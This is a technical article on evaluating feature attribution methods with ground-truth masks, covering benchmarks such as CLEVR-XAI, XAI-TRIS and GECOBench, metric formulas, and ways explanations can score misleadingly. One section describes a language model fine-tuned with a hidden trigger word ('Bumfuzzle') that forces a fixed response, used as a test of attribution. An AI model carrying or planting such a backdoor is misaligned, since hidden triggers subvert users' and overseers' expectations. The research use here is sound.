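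Rank accuracy can depend on how the software orders tied pixels. If map A gave every irrelevant pixel exactly 0, five relevant and ninety irrelevant pixels would tie for sixth place. Ties like this are common with sparse methods such as the lasso form of LIME.

None of these metrics considers how far misplaced attribution is from the relevant region. The earth mover's distance does. It treats the scores as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to move them into the shape of the mask, where moving one unit by one pixel costs 1. Clark and colleagues first scale the map and the mask to the same total. If OT is the resulting cost and δ the greatest distance between any two pixels, their score is

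1 − OT / δ.

In one example, the first two of five pixels in a row are relevant. The target is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), and δ is 4.

| Scores | Mass accuracy | Cost | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3.5 | 0.125 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.625 |

Mass accuracy is 0 whether the attribution falls just outside the mask or far from it, while the earth mover's score differs between the two cases. But the earth mover's score also penalizes the first map for using only one of the two relevant pixels. Clark and colleagues added mass accuracy to their benchmark because it does not have this penalty.

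Dividing by the longest possible distance, δ, also pushes most scores toward 1. In a 64 by 64 image, δ is about 89, so moving a perfect map five pixels to the side lowers its score only to 0.94. The metric also needs a meaningful distance between features. Pixels and time steps have one, but there is no natural distance between a patient's age and blood pressure.

### The CLEVR-XAI experiment

CLEVR is a visual reasoning test made up of computer-generated pictures of simple three-dimensional objects and questions about them. Arras and colleagues used its generator to make 10,000 new pictures, each with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface, and about 140,000 questions. They also rendered each picture with the lights off and a different colour for every object, which gave them the objects' exact outlines. Of the questions, 39,761 are simple ones about a single object, for example what material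 a tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the strictest mask contains only that object. The other 100,000 questions involve counting, comparison or position and can have several relevant objects.

Asking questions about a picture makes the test harder than ordinary image classification, because the same picture needs a different explanation for each question and a method can't succeed by highlighting everything that stands out. A map spread evenly over all the objects would put only about 428 / 2,654, or 16%, of its attribution on the right one.

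Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image regions, taking the question into account. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored explanations only for those answers. Including wrong answers would have made the comparison less reliable, because the network may have based them on the wrong object. In one case it answered that a yellow ball was brown, and every method put a 0.0 share of attribution on the ball. The network had apparently based its answer on a nearby brown cylinder.

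They compared ten methods, always explaining the network's raw score for its chosen answer. The table shows seven, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Guided Backprop computes gradients but drops negative signals at every ReLU, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

| Method | One object, mass | One object, rank | All objects, mass | All objects, rank |
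|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Uniform map (mass) or random order (rank) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

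LRP scores clearly higher than Integrated Gradients when only the target object counts as relevant. When every object counts, the two score about the same, so most of the attribution that Integrated Gradients misplaces must fall on other objects and not on the background. Whether LRP is better or the two are equally good therefore depends on the mask. The pattern is the same for complex questions, where LRP rises from 0.82 with the strictest mask to 0.96 with the loosest, and Integrated Gradients rises from 0.67 to 0.97.

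Mass accuracy varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for LRP, 0.27 for Integrated Gradients and 0.33 for SmoothGrad. For one question about the material of a large ball, LRP put 98% of its attribution on the ball and SmoothGrad put only 3% there, although the network was almost certain of its correct answer.

These results are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the benchmark itself. They acknowledge this and note that an ideal method would need no tuning. For Integrated Gradients, the best baseline was a uniform grey that matched the average colour of the training pictures. With the usual black baseline, its mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27, a drop three times the gap between Integrated Gradients and LRP. This drop is probably because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline,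 and the grey surface differs from black everywhere. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend.

Geiger and colleagues later found a similar effect in medical images. They applied Integrated Gradients to recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where a disease can show up as missing pressure. Missing pressure has a value near zero, so it barely differs from a baseline of zeros. The false positive attribution rate, the share of attribution outside the region that the mask marks as diseased, was 0.85. It fell to 0.72 when they used a generative model to make a healthy version of each recording and took that as the baseline. On chest X-rays, the best generated baseline lowered the rate from 0.92 to 0.85.

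In CLEVR-XAI, scores were higher when the questions were limited to objects of more than 1,000 pixels. The plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82, passing Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.80. Arras and colleagues attribute the general rise to easier questions, since small and hidden objects are excluded. Mask size probably contributes too, because a uniform map would score at least 0.06 on these objects, more than twice its average over all the questions.

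Using the target object's mask assumes that the network uses only that object. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. Mass accuracy hardly changed, with LRP scoring 0.87 instead of 0.85. This is reassuring, but the evidence is indirect because it relies on the attributions under test. The network could still use shadows, which lie outside the masks, to recognise shapes. Applying the replacement test described earlier to the shadows and the other objects would check the assumption without any attribution method.

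### A trigger word in a prompt

The text test in XAI-Units measures how much attribution goes to a rare word that triggers a fixed response. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to respond to "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character and otherwise answer as before. Both versions responded to the trigger every time. One still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems, like the original model, but the version trained harder on the trigger solved only 8%.

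The score for text has a signed numerator. If T is the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the trigger,

text score = Σ_{i∈T} aᵢ / Σᵢ max(aᵢ, 0).

Lee and colleagues describe the denominator as the positive attributions of the "other tokens", which would leave out the trigger. But a perfect explanation would then have a denominator of zero, and their reported average of exactly 1.000 would require the trigger's attribution to equal the sum of all the others on practically every prompt. They probably included the trigger in the denominator, as in the formula above.

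The score can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. Suppose the trigger consists of two tokens with attributions of 2 and −3, and two other tokens receive 4 and −1. The numerator is 2 − 3 = −1 and the denominator is 2 + 4 = 6, so the score is −0.17. A negative score means that, according to the explanation, the trigger as a whole made the response less likely.

| Method | Milder model | Stricter model |
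|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, but the scores are very different. Feature ablation measures changes in the output directly, so its low score on the milder model can't come from a poor approximation. The other tokens probably did affect the target. A model can give the same response every time even though each token slightly changes that response's probability, and these small effects add up in a long prompt. If removing the trigger lowered the target by 5, and removing each of 200 other tokens lowered it by 0.3, the score would be 5 / (5 + 200 × 0.3), or about 0.077.

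The trigger, "bumfuzzle", is rare enough that the tokenizer probably splits it into several tokens, which may also affect the score. If some of those tokens are enough to set off the response, ablating one token at a time understates each token's importance. Ablating the whole word at once would show whether this happens. Either way, the gap between 0.078 and 1.000 mainly reflects a difference between the two models.

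Integrated Gradients does badly even on the stricter model, where ablation shows that the trigger matters. Its score there has a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.239, so many prompts probably had negative scores. Lee and colleagues suspect that the straight-line path from baseline to input causes the poor results, since a point halfway between two tokens has no meaning.

A high text score can also be misleading, because negative attributions on other words don't count. If the trigger receives 1 and two other words receive −5 each, the text score is a perfect 1, but the trigger's share of absolute attribution is only 1/11.

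### Disagreement between metrics and between datasets

In CLEVR-XAI, the two metrics broadly agree on the strict mask, which Arras and colleagues take as a sign that both are sound. They agree less when the mask includes all the objects. SmoothGrad then has a higher mass accuracy than Grad-CAM (0.73 against 0.32) but a lower rank accuracy (0.34 against 0.39). It seems to put a few very large values on the objects and to order the remaining pixels poorly, somewhat like map A above. The comparison is imperfect because the settings and pooling differ between the two metrics.

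Geiger and colleagues found a sharper conflict on the oesophagus recordings. One explanation they tested was the difference between a recording and its generated healthy version. It had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how well the scores rank relevant pixels above irrelevant ones. But 87% of its total attribution fell outside the mask, and it had the worst mean squared error against the mask. As in map C, the differences were largest in the diseased regions, but weak differences covered the rest of the image.

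Metrics that don't use a mask can disagree even more with those that do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, compares explanations before and after scrambling a network's weights or its training labels. Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. In CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backprop did well and Grad-CAM came last on the strict mask. Arras and colleagues suspect that the scrambling tests are too far removed from explaining a real prediction. But the results needn't contradict each other, because passing a scrambling test shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it highlights the right place. A map that does highlight the right place may do so partly because objects have strong edges. Edges can't be the whole explanation in CLEVR-XAI, since Guided Backprop put 58% of its attribution on the target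 object, compared with the 16% expected from highlighting all the objects equally.

Geiger and colleagues also compared mask metrics with the test that erases the highest-scoring pixels. As a reference, they took an ordinary Integrated Gradients map and set everything outside the mask to zero, which gave it perfect mass accuracy. If attribution in the diseased region led to better results on the test, the classifier's confidence should have fallen quickly for this map, but it did not on any of their three datasets. The classifier may have used information outside the mask, or the replaced pixels may have disrupted its predictions, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

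Rankings also change between datasets. Geiger and colleagues tried five standard baselines with the same attribution method. These are the false positive attribution rates, where lower is better.

| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
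| Average over training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The last row averages the attributions from using each of 50 randomly chosen training images as the baseline. The best baseline differs by dataset: training images for the oesophagus, blurring for the X-rays and zeros for the brain scans. Gevaert and colleagues had already found, for a wider set of image metrics, that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. The metrics also seemed to measure different properties of an attribution map.

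### Choosing by purpose

Mask error is better when the size of an error matters and the target stays the same. A developer checking an attribution library on a handcrafted network wants to know whether an unused feature receives 0.001 or 8, and a share might not show the difference. Mass accuracy is more useful for comparing models whose outputs have different units, or for judging how much of a heatmap would direct a doctor's attention to the wrong part of a scan. Absolute values are the safest conversion for that purpose because they count errors of both signs and do not give extra weight to the largest attributions.

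If people will see only a short list of features, the metric should score a list of that length. A bank that gives each rejected applicant four reasons should measure how many of the top four features are relevant, regardless of how many relevant features the model has. Rank accuracy would instead score as many features as the mask contains, but applicants never see a list of that length. The pointing game suits a system that marks a single spot in an image, if the test also reports how often choosing the centre would have scored a hit.

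The earth mover's distance suits cases where attribution close to the relevant features is still useful, such as directing a radiologist to roughly the right area. It is a poor check on whether a model ignores the background, since attribution just outside the object barely increases the distance.

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy computed on absolute values, like mask error, stay the same when every attribution has the wrong sign. If a user needs to know whether high blood pressure raised or lowered a predicted risk, the test needs exact attributions, or at least the correct sign for each relevant feature.

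For any metric, evaluators should fix the sign conversion, pooling rule and attribution settings before scoring, or choose them on separate examples. In CLEVR-XAI, changing only the baseline moved Integrated Gradients from near the bottom of the table to second place.

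## Poor explanations that score well

Anyone who has the mask can get a perfect mask error without running the model, by assigning zero attribution to every irrelevant feature. The relevant features can have any attribution, including zero. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) say that an explanation solves a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores better. They ask why researchers invent attribution methods and then test them on a metric, instead of searching for the explanation that solves it.

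One reason for caution is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for this effect in explanations of a sentiment classifier, using two common metrics. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted probability as words are deleted from the most important to the least. Sufficiency is the average gap from the full sentence's probability as words are added to an empty sentence in the same order, so lower is better. They searched for the word order that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency and reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for a random order. The resulting explanations also did well on most other metrics, and Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that these explanations exploited quirks of the classifier.

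This reassuring result does not apply to mask error. Searching for the most comprehensive explanation requires running the classifier on many shortened sentences, so the explanation found contains information about the classifier. By contrast, minimizing mask error requires only the mask. Even a method without access to the mask can easily get a low score, for example by making all its attributions small.

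### Zero, shrunken and rescaled attributions

On the linear model with correct attributions (3, −2, 0, 0), an all-zero attribution has a mask error of 0 but an MSE of (9 + 4) / 4 = 3.25. Dividing every attribution by ten divides the mask error by a hundred but leaves mass accuracy unchanged.

A method can shrink attributions even when no one is trying to game the score. When features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, lasso regression moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.5, the coefficients (3, −2, 0.1, −0.1) become (2.5, −1.5, 0, 0). The mask error improves from 0.01 to 0, but the MSE worsens from 0.005 to 0.125.

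LIME's scores fit this pattern. The lasso form had a lower mask error than the linear form on the trained uncertainty networks. But on networks that Lee and colleagues trained to compute a weighted sum, the lasso form had a higher MSE over all features, 0.006 against 0.001 for the linear form. The two comparisons used different datasets and networks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

If attributions are small everywhere, the first remedy is to normalise them, for instance by using mass accuracy and reporting separately any all-zero maps.

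A second remedy is to check whether the attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. On the linear model the change is 1, but the attributions (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1) add up to only 0.1. The check is fair for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, which are all designed to have this property, but not for feature ablation, which is not.

Bad attributions can also pass. The lasso coefficients above still add up to 1 because the positive and negative coefficients shrink by the same amount. When one feature completely cancels another, the output does not change, so attributions of zero to both features pass even though they hide the conflict.

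The third remedy is to report a score on the relevant features beside the mask error. If the exact attributions are known, this score can be the mean squared error against them. If only a mask is known, one can remove the features that received the highest attributions and record how much the target changes. An all-zero map does not rank the features, so it cannot do better than chance on this test.

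### Confident predictions

Attributions to a probability also shrink when the network is nearly certain. If a supposedly common feature has a value of 2 and its learned weights for two classes differ by 0.5, it adds 1 to the difference between the two logits. Input times gradient on the first class's probability p is then 2 × 0.5 × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 1.

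The table compares an example where the logits differ by 1 with one where they differ by 10. All the methods use a baseline of zeros, and the feature contributes 1 to the difference in both cases.

| Method and target | Logits differ by 1 | Logits differ by 10 | Fall in squared attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, probability | 0.197 | 0.000045 | 19 million times |
| Feature ablation, probability | 0.231 | 0.000078 | 8.8 million times |
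| Integrated Gradients, probability | 0.231 | 0.050 | 21 times |
| All three, difference between logits | 1 | 1 | None |

The tiny numbers are correct for the probability. If the network already assigns a probability of 99.995%, removing this feature lowers it to 99.988%. The numbers are misleading only if someone takes them to mean that the network doesn't use the feature.

Confidence also distorts comparisons between methods. In the second example, Integrated Gradients has a mask error about 1.2 million times that of input times gradient, although both describe the same network correctly by their own definitions. Integrated Gradients has the larger error because its path includes points where the network is still uncertain.

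The problem also affects comparisons between networks. If further training multiplied every weight by ten, each input's predicted class would stay the same, but the network's probabilities would be more extreme. Input times gradient in the first example would fall from 0.197 to 0.00045, and the squared error would fall by a factor of nearly 190,000.

One can detect the problem by grouping the test examples by predicted probability and computing the mask error for each group. If the error falls steeply as confidence rises, the average depends more on confidence than on the feature.

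The remedy is to explain the difference between two logits. A truly common feature adds the same amount to both, so its correct attribution is zero and the mask is valid, unlike with a single logit. With more than two classes, one can subtract the average attribution over all classes from the attribution for the chosen class. The inventors of DeepLIFT recommend this step, and Lee and colleagues used it to reduce DeepLIFT's mask error on the handcrafted network's logits from 0.991 to 0.000.

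### Leaving out relevant features

Mask error ignores the attributions of relevant features, and mass accuracy adds them together. A method that produces attributions of (3, 0, 0, 0) for the linear model therefore gets a mask error of 0 and a mass accuracy of 1, although the model also uses x₂. If x₁ were an applicant's income and x₂ their debts, the applicant would not learn from this explanation that their debts had counted against them.

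GECOBench and XAI-TRIS deliberately allow an explanation to score well when it omits some relevant features. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a four-word sentence whose first two words determine the label. Scores of (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) have a mass accuracy of 0.9, even though the second word receives nothing. In GECOBench, "she" and "her" in the same sentence both reveal the grammatical gender, so a model can classify the sentence from either word alone. An explanation that highlights only "she" would then be correct. Clark and colleagues make the same argument for the pixels in XAI-TRIS.

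This is reasonable when nobody knows which of the relevant features the model uses. However, the score is the same whether the model ignores the second word or the method missed it. Replacing that word and running the model again would help distinguish the two cases.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, propose measuring soundness and completeness separately. Let I be the set of features that the model uses and A the set of features with attributions above zero. Soundness is the share of all attribution that falls on features in I, so it is mass accuracy with a mask based on the model. Completeness is the share of the model's predictive information that belongs to features in both A and I. Despite its name, this measure is unrelated to the completeness property that attributions add up to the change in output.

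For the linear model, we can take the sizes of the two contributions, 3 and 2, as the predictive information.

| Size of the attributions | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, 0.001, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The second row has perfect soundness, but the omission lowers its completeness. The last row shows a weakness in the bare definition, which counts a feature as found if its attribution is positive, however small.

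Li and colleagues avoid this in practice by removing every feature whose attribution exceeds a chosen threshold, filling the gaps with estimates from the remaining pixels, and measuring how far the model's accuracy falls. A larger fall means greater completeness at that threshold. In the last row, a threshold of 0.1 would remove x₁ and leave x₂.

The procedure for estimating soundness adds features in batches, starting with the highest attributions. If a batch barely raises the accuracy, its attribution counts as misplaced. Once the accuracy reaches a set level, the soundness estimate is the attribution that was not misplaced divided by the total added so far. This needs no mask, but it assumes that higher accuracy always means more predictive information.

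In a test on a linear classifier with 200 inputs and known correct attributions, soundness stayed at 1 when random parts of those attributions were deleted. A benchmark that reports only soundness, or only a mask-based share, would not have detected the deletions.

Redundant features cause problems for both measures. If either of two features is enough for a correct answer, removing one does not lower the accuracy, so a method that identifies only that feature appears to have found nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution can depend on which others are present, and add features in batches partly to reduce the resulting bias.

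### XAI-TRIS and maps that ignore the model

A method can also score well because the relevant features are easy to spot in the input. XAI-TRIS shows how large this effect can be. Its 64 by 64 pixel images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. Clark and colleagues built four classification problems and placed the shapes on three kinds of background: independent noise at each pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are correlated, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. Each of the twelve combinations of problem and background has 40,000 images.

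The strength of the shapes was set separately for each problem and background so that the networks would reach an average accuracy of at least 80%. The last two columns give the weight of the shape in the mixture of shape and noise.

| Problem | What separates the classes | Weight, independent noise | Weight, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T or an L, each in a fixed place, added to the noise | 0.03 | 0.02 |
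| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they rescale the noise beneath them | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Rigid | A T or an L in any position, turned by multiples of 90 degrees | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether both are brighter or both darker than the background | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every problem. They used logistic regression only on the linear problem, because it cannot solve the others. They trained each model five times and explained only test images that all the suitable models had classified correctly. They applied sixteen attribution methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, several versions of SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, mostly with default settings and a baseline of zeros.

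Clark and colleagues also scored four maps that don't use the network: the outputs of two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random noise, and the image itself with negative values made positive. They call these maps baselines, but "control maps" avoids confusion with the reference input.

On correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method in the rigid and XOR problems. No attribution method was best overall. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different explanations. The convolutional network's explanations scored better in the rigid problem, while the fully connected network's did relatively better when the shapes had fixed positions.

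The filter's success is easy to reproduce on a single row of pixels. A one-dimensional Laplace filter adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself. Take a smooth background that rises from 1.0 to 1.7 in steps of 0.1, and add 1 to the fourth and fifth pixels as the shape:

1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.3, 2.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7.

The filter gives 0 wherever the background rises steadily, and a value of magnitude 1 at the third, fourth, fifth and sixth pixels. If we leave out the two end pixels, which lack a neighbour, half of the total falls on the shape, compared with a third for a uniform map. In XAI-TRIS the mask also includes the blurred fringe around each shape. If we widen the mask here by one pixel on each side, the filter gets a perfect score of 1.

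The filter would give the same map for a network that ignored the shape. Its high score therefore shows that the mask is easy to guess from the picture, and an attribution method with the same score may also be recovering the mask from the picture alone. Evaluators should include control maps in any benchmark of this kind and compare each method with the best control on the same images. Random noise alone is too weak a control for pictures because it contains no information about where the objects are.

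Correlated backgrounds also lowered most scores, particularly the mass accuracy in the rigid problem. Clark and colleagues attribute this to background pixels acting as suppressors, and the networks' accuracy supports that explanation. In the linear problem, the networks were right about 90% of the time on independent noise and almost always on correlated noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the correlated noise. The networks probably used nearby background pixels to estimate the noise and cancel it.

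In three of the four problems, however, the shapes also had a lower weight on the correlated background, which may have affected the scores. Only the XOR problem used the same weight for both backgrounds. Clark and colleagues also caution that the shapes in the rigid problem had to be unusually prominent for the networks to reach the required accuracy. Objects in real photographs are usually less conspicuous.

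Text benchmarks need different controls. For GECOBench, Wilming and colleagues used random scores and the covariance between each word and the label. A word's covariance with the label is the same for every sentence and every network, so it explains nothing about how BERT classifies a sentence. Yet no attribution method surpassed it. This is expected, because the mask marks words that are associated with the label, and the covariance measures that association directly. Integrated Gradients did consistently beat the random scores for every version of BERT.

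Li and colleagues went further and designed attribution methods to suit particular masks. They made one dataset with square watermarks that revealed the class and another with stripes across whole rows. One of their methods favoured squares and the other averaged attributions along rows. Each put more than 90% of its attribution on the right features in the dataset it was designed for, and 60% or less in the other. The square-based method also did best on a pixel-removal test with the square watermarks but worst on ordinary photographs, where it was compared with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. Testing on several kinds of mask would reveal such specialisation.

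### Better scores on later versions of the test

Later work has raised scores on XAI-TRIS, but a higher score can have several causes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduces PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around one example, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that linear model's output among nearby training examples. PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS after its inventors tuned every method on separate validation images from the same benchmark. This tuning was fair to the competing methods, but the resulting settings may suit the benchmark's shapes better than other data.

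Another argument for PatternLocal is a proof that it gives a suppressor zero attribution in a small XOR problem, whatever the size of the neighbourhood. The proof assumes that features have the same covariances in the neighbourhood as in the whole dataset, which holds only when the neighbourhood includes practically all the data. In a narrow neighbourhood, the covariances between features nearly vanish, and the suppressor regains most of the weight it had in the linear model.

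Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, changed the data instead. Whitening replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, each with a variance of 1. They applied five whitening or closely related transforms to small XAI-TRIS images with correlated backgrounds and trained new networks on the results. The best three brought the average scores nearly back to the level for independent noise, although the benefit varied between attribution methods.

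The two-sensor example suggests why this need not mean better explanations. There, x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n, and the model is x₁ − x₂. With a noise variance of 1, sphering, one of the best three transforms, produces

z₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/√5, z₂ = (3x₂ − x₁)/√5.

In these features the same model is 0.894z₁ − 0.447z₂, and its output is unchanged. The first feature's share of the absolute weight rises from a half to two thirds, so the score improves. But z₂ equals (2n − y)/√5, which contains the label, so it is no longer a suppressor. A mask carried over from x₂ would wrongly mark it as irrelevant.

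Scores can also depend on how the data encode brightness. Suppose a network multiplies a background pixel of brightness 0.9 by 2. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient gives the pixel an attribution of 1.8. If we store the pixel as darkness instead, its value is 0.1, and an equivalent network has a weight of −2 and an adjusted constant. The attribution is then −0.2, and its square is 81 times smaller.

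*Feature salience* describes this effect in trained networks. With the usual encoding, all five attribution methods gave an area of an image more importance when it contained a bright watermark. With the encoding reversed, Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the area less importance when it contained the watermark, although the networks classified the images equally well. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three groups of networks. An evaluator can test for this effect by recomputing the score with another encoding or baseline.

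### Training a network to lower the score

So far the network has stayed fixed while the explanation changed. One can also train the network so that its explanations score better. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Their loss adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

Here pₙₖ is the probability of class k on example n, and the θⱼ are the network's weights. In the mask A, a 1 marks a feature as irrelevant, which is the opposite of the convention used so far. The middle term sums the squared gradients on those features, so it resembles mask error with the plain gradient as the attribution method. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that this term and the prediction error have similar magnitudes. Examples without annotations can have a mask of zeros, which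 adds no penalty.

One training method shrinks the gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarging those on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. Even a relevant feature may have a small gradient far from the boundary between classes.

The choice of target also affects the penalty. In a linear softmax network with two classes, let D be the difference between a feature's two weights. The gradient inside the penalty is then D(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of the first class. For the earlier feature with D = 0.5, the gradient's size is 0.231 when the logits differ by 1 and 0.500 when they differ by 10. Making the network more confident therefore does not remove the penalty, though it could if the penalty used the gradient of the probability. The penalty does vanish at p = 0.5, whatever the value of D, so it has little effect on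 examples where p is close to 0.5.

### Whether a lower penalty means less reliance

In this linear network, if the penalty is zero on at least one marked example with p other than 0.5, D must be zero. The feature then adds the same amount to both logits and cannot change the probabilities for any input.

The argument fails for non-linear networks, because a gradient describes the network only at the point where one computes it. Suppose an irrelevant feature c is always 0 or 1, and the network uses it through

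h(c) = ReLU(2c − 0.5) − ReLU(2c − 1.5).

This function is 0 at c = 0, 1 at c = 1, and flat around both points. If the difference between the logits is 10h(c) − 5, changing c from 0 to 1 raises the first class's probability from 0.007 to 0.993. Yet the gradient is zero on every training example, so the penalty is zero. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) claims that the loss prevents the model from focusing on the masked region. That claim is too strong for networks that can compute such functions. How often training produces such functions is an empirical question.

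Experiments without a penalty give mixed evidence on whether attributions follow reliance. In the image test by Lee and colleagues, when a convolutional network was trained on shapes with balanced backgrounds, about 95% of the absolute attribution was on the shapes. When certain shapes appeared more often with certain backgrounds, that share fell to between 50% and 53%, depending on the method. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.93, as one would expect if the network had learned to use the background. For a vision transformer, the shares fell from roughly 70% to between 49% and 58%. In this experiment, attribution on the background increased with apparent reliance on it.

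*Feature salience* trained one group of networks to tell cats from dogs when 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. For a second group, half of the pictures of each animal had one. The paper measures accuracy as the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The first group's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, while the second group scored 0.89 whether or not the watermark was informative. The first group had therefore come to depend on the watermark.

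The attributions hardly reflected this. In both groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across these two groups, training type explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in that ratio, while the watermark's presence explained 61% to 70%. Because the ratio is the area's share of the attribution divided by its share of the pixels, a mass accuracy score for the same area would show the same pattern.

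The second group may still have used the watermarked area, for instance to remove the watermark from the animal beneath it, so attribution there was not necessarily wrong. But no one could have told from the scores alone which networks would fail once the watermark changed its meaning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results diverge. An entire background gives a network far more to use than a faint mark does, and the watermark's bright, sharp edges receive attribution whatever the network has learned.

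A penalty can also push a model from one bad feature to another. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) discusses text models in which one part selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. A penalty on misleading words is low for the right words, but it is also low for words that are plain noise. Suppose the prediction loss is 0.2 with the right words, 0.3 with misleading ones and 1.0 with noise, and a penalty of λ is added only for misleading words. At λ = 0.05, the total loss with misleading words is 0.35, close enough to 0.2 that the model may still select them. At λ = 2, it is 2.3, and a model that starts with misleading words can lower its loss by switching to noise, which reduces the penalty to zero even though the model hasn't found the right words.

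One alternative is to compare outputs directly. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs of inputs that differ only in a misleading attribute, such as the same animal with and without a watermark, so the classification should be the same for both. During training, the method compares how much each learned feature contributes to the class scores for the two inputs and corrects the network when those contributions differ. Suitable pairs can be harder to make than a mask, but a pair with c = 0 and c = 1 would immediately expose the function h(c).

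The replacement test described earlier can also check a network trained with the gradient penalty. If replacing the masked features changes the predictions, the network still relies on those features, even if the penalty has fallen close to zero.

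## Faithful explanations that score badly

Mask error counts any attribution to a feature marked 0, even a correct one. In the earlier two-class softmax example, the class weights are (2, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and the input is (1, 1, 2). The mask marks the third feature as irrelevant because it adds the same amount to both logits, which softmax cancels. If someone explains the first logit instead of the first probability, the third feature gets an attribution of 3 × 2 = 6, and the mask error is 36. The attribution is correct, since setting the feature to zero lowers the first logit from 8 to 2, but the mask marks which features affect the probabilities, not the logits.

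### A mask for another target

Subtracting each feature's mean contribution over the classes brings the attributions into line with the mask.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the first logit | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Contribution to the second logit | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| First logit minus the mean | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

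The last row explains the first logit minus the average logit, which is 8 − 7.5 = 0.5. The common feature cancels in this difference, so the mask error falls from 36 to 0 and the mass accuracy rises from 2/8 = 0.25 to 1. The subtraction changes the target being explained and does not correct a mistake, because the first row had none.

People can easily make this error. PyTorch's usual loss function for classifiers applies softmax itself, so many networks return logits. Anyone who passes such a network straight to an attribution library gets an explanation of a logit.

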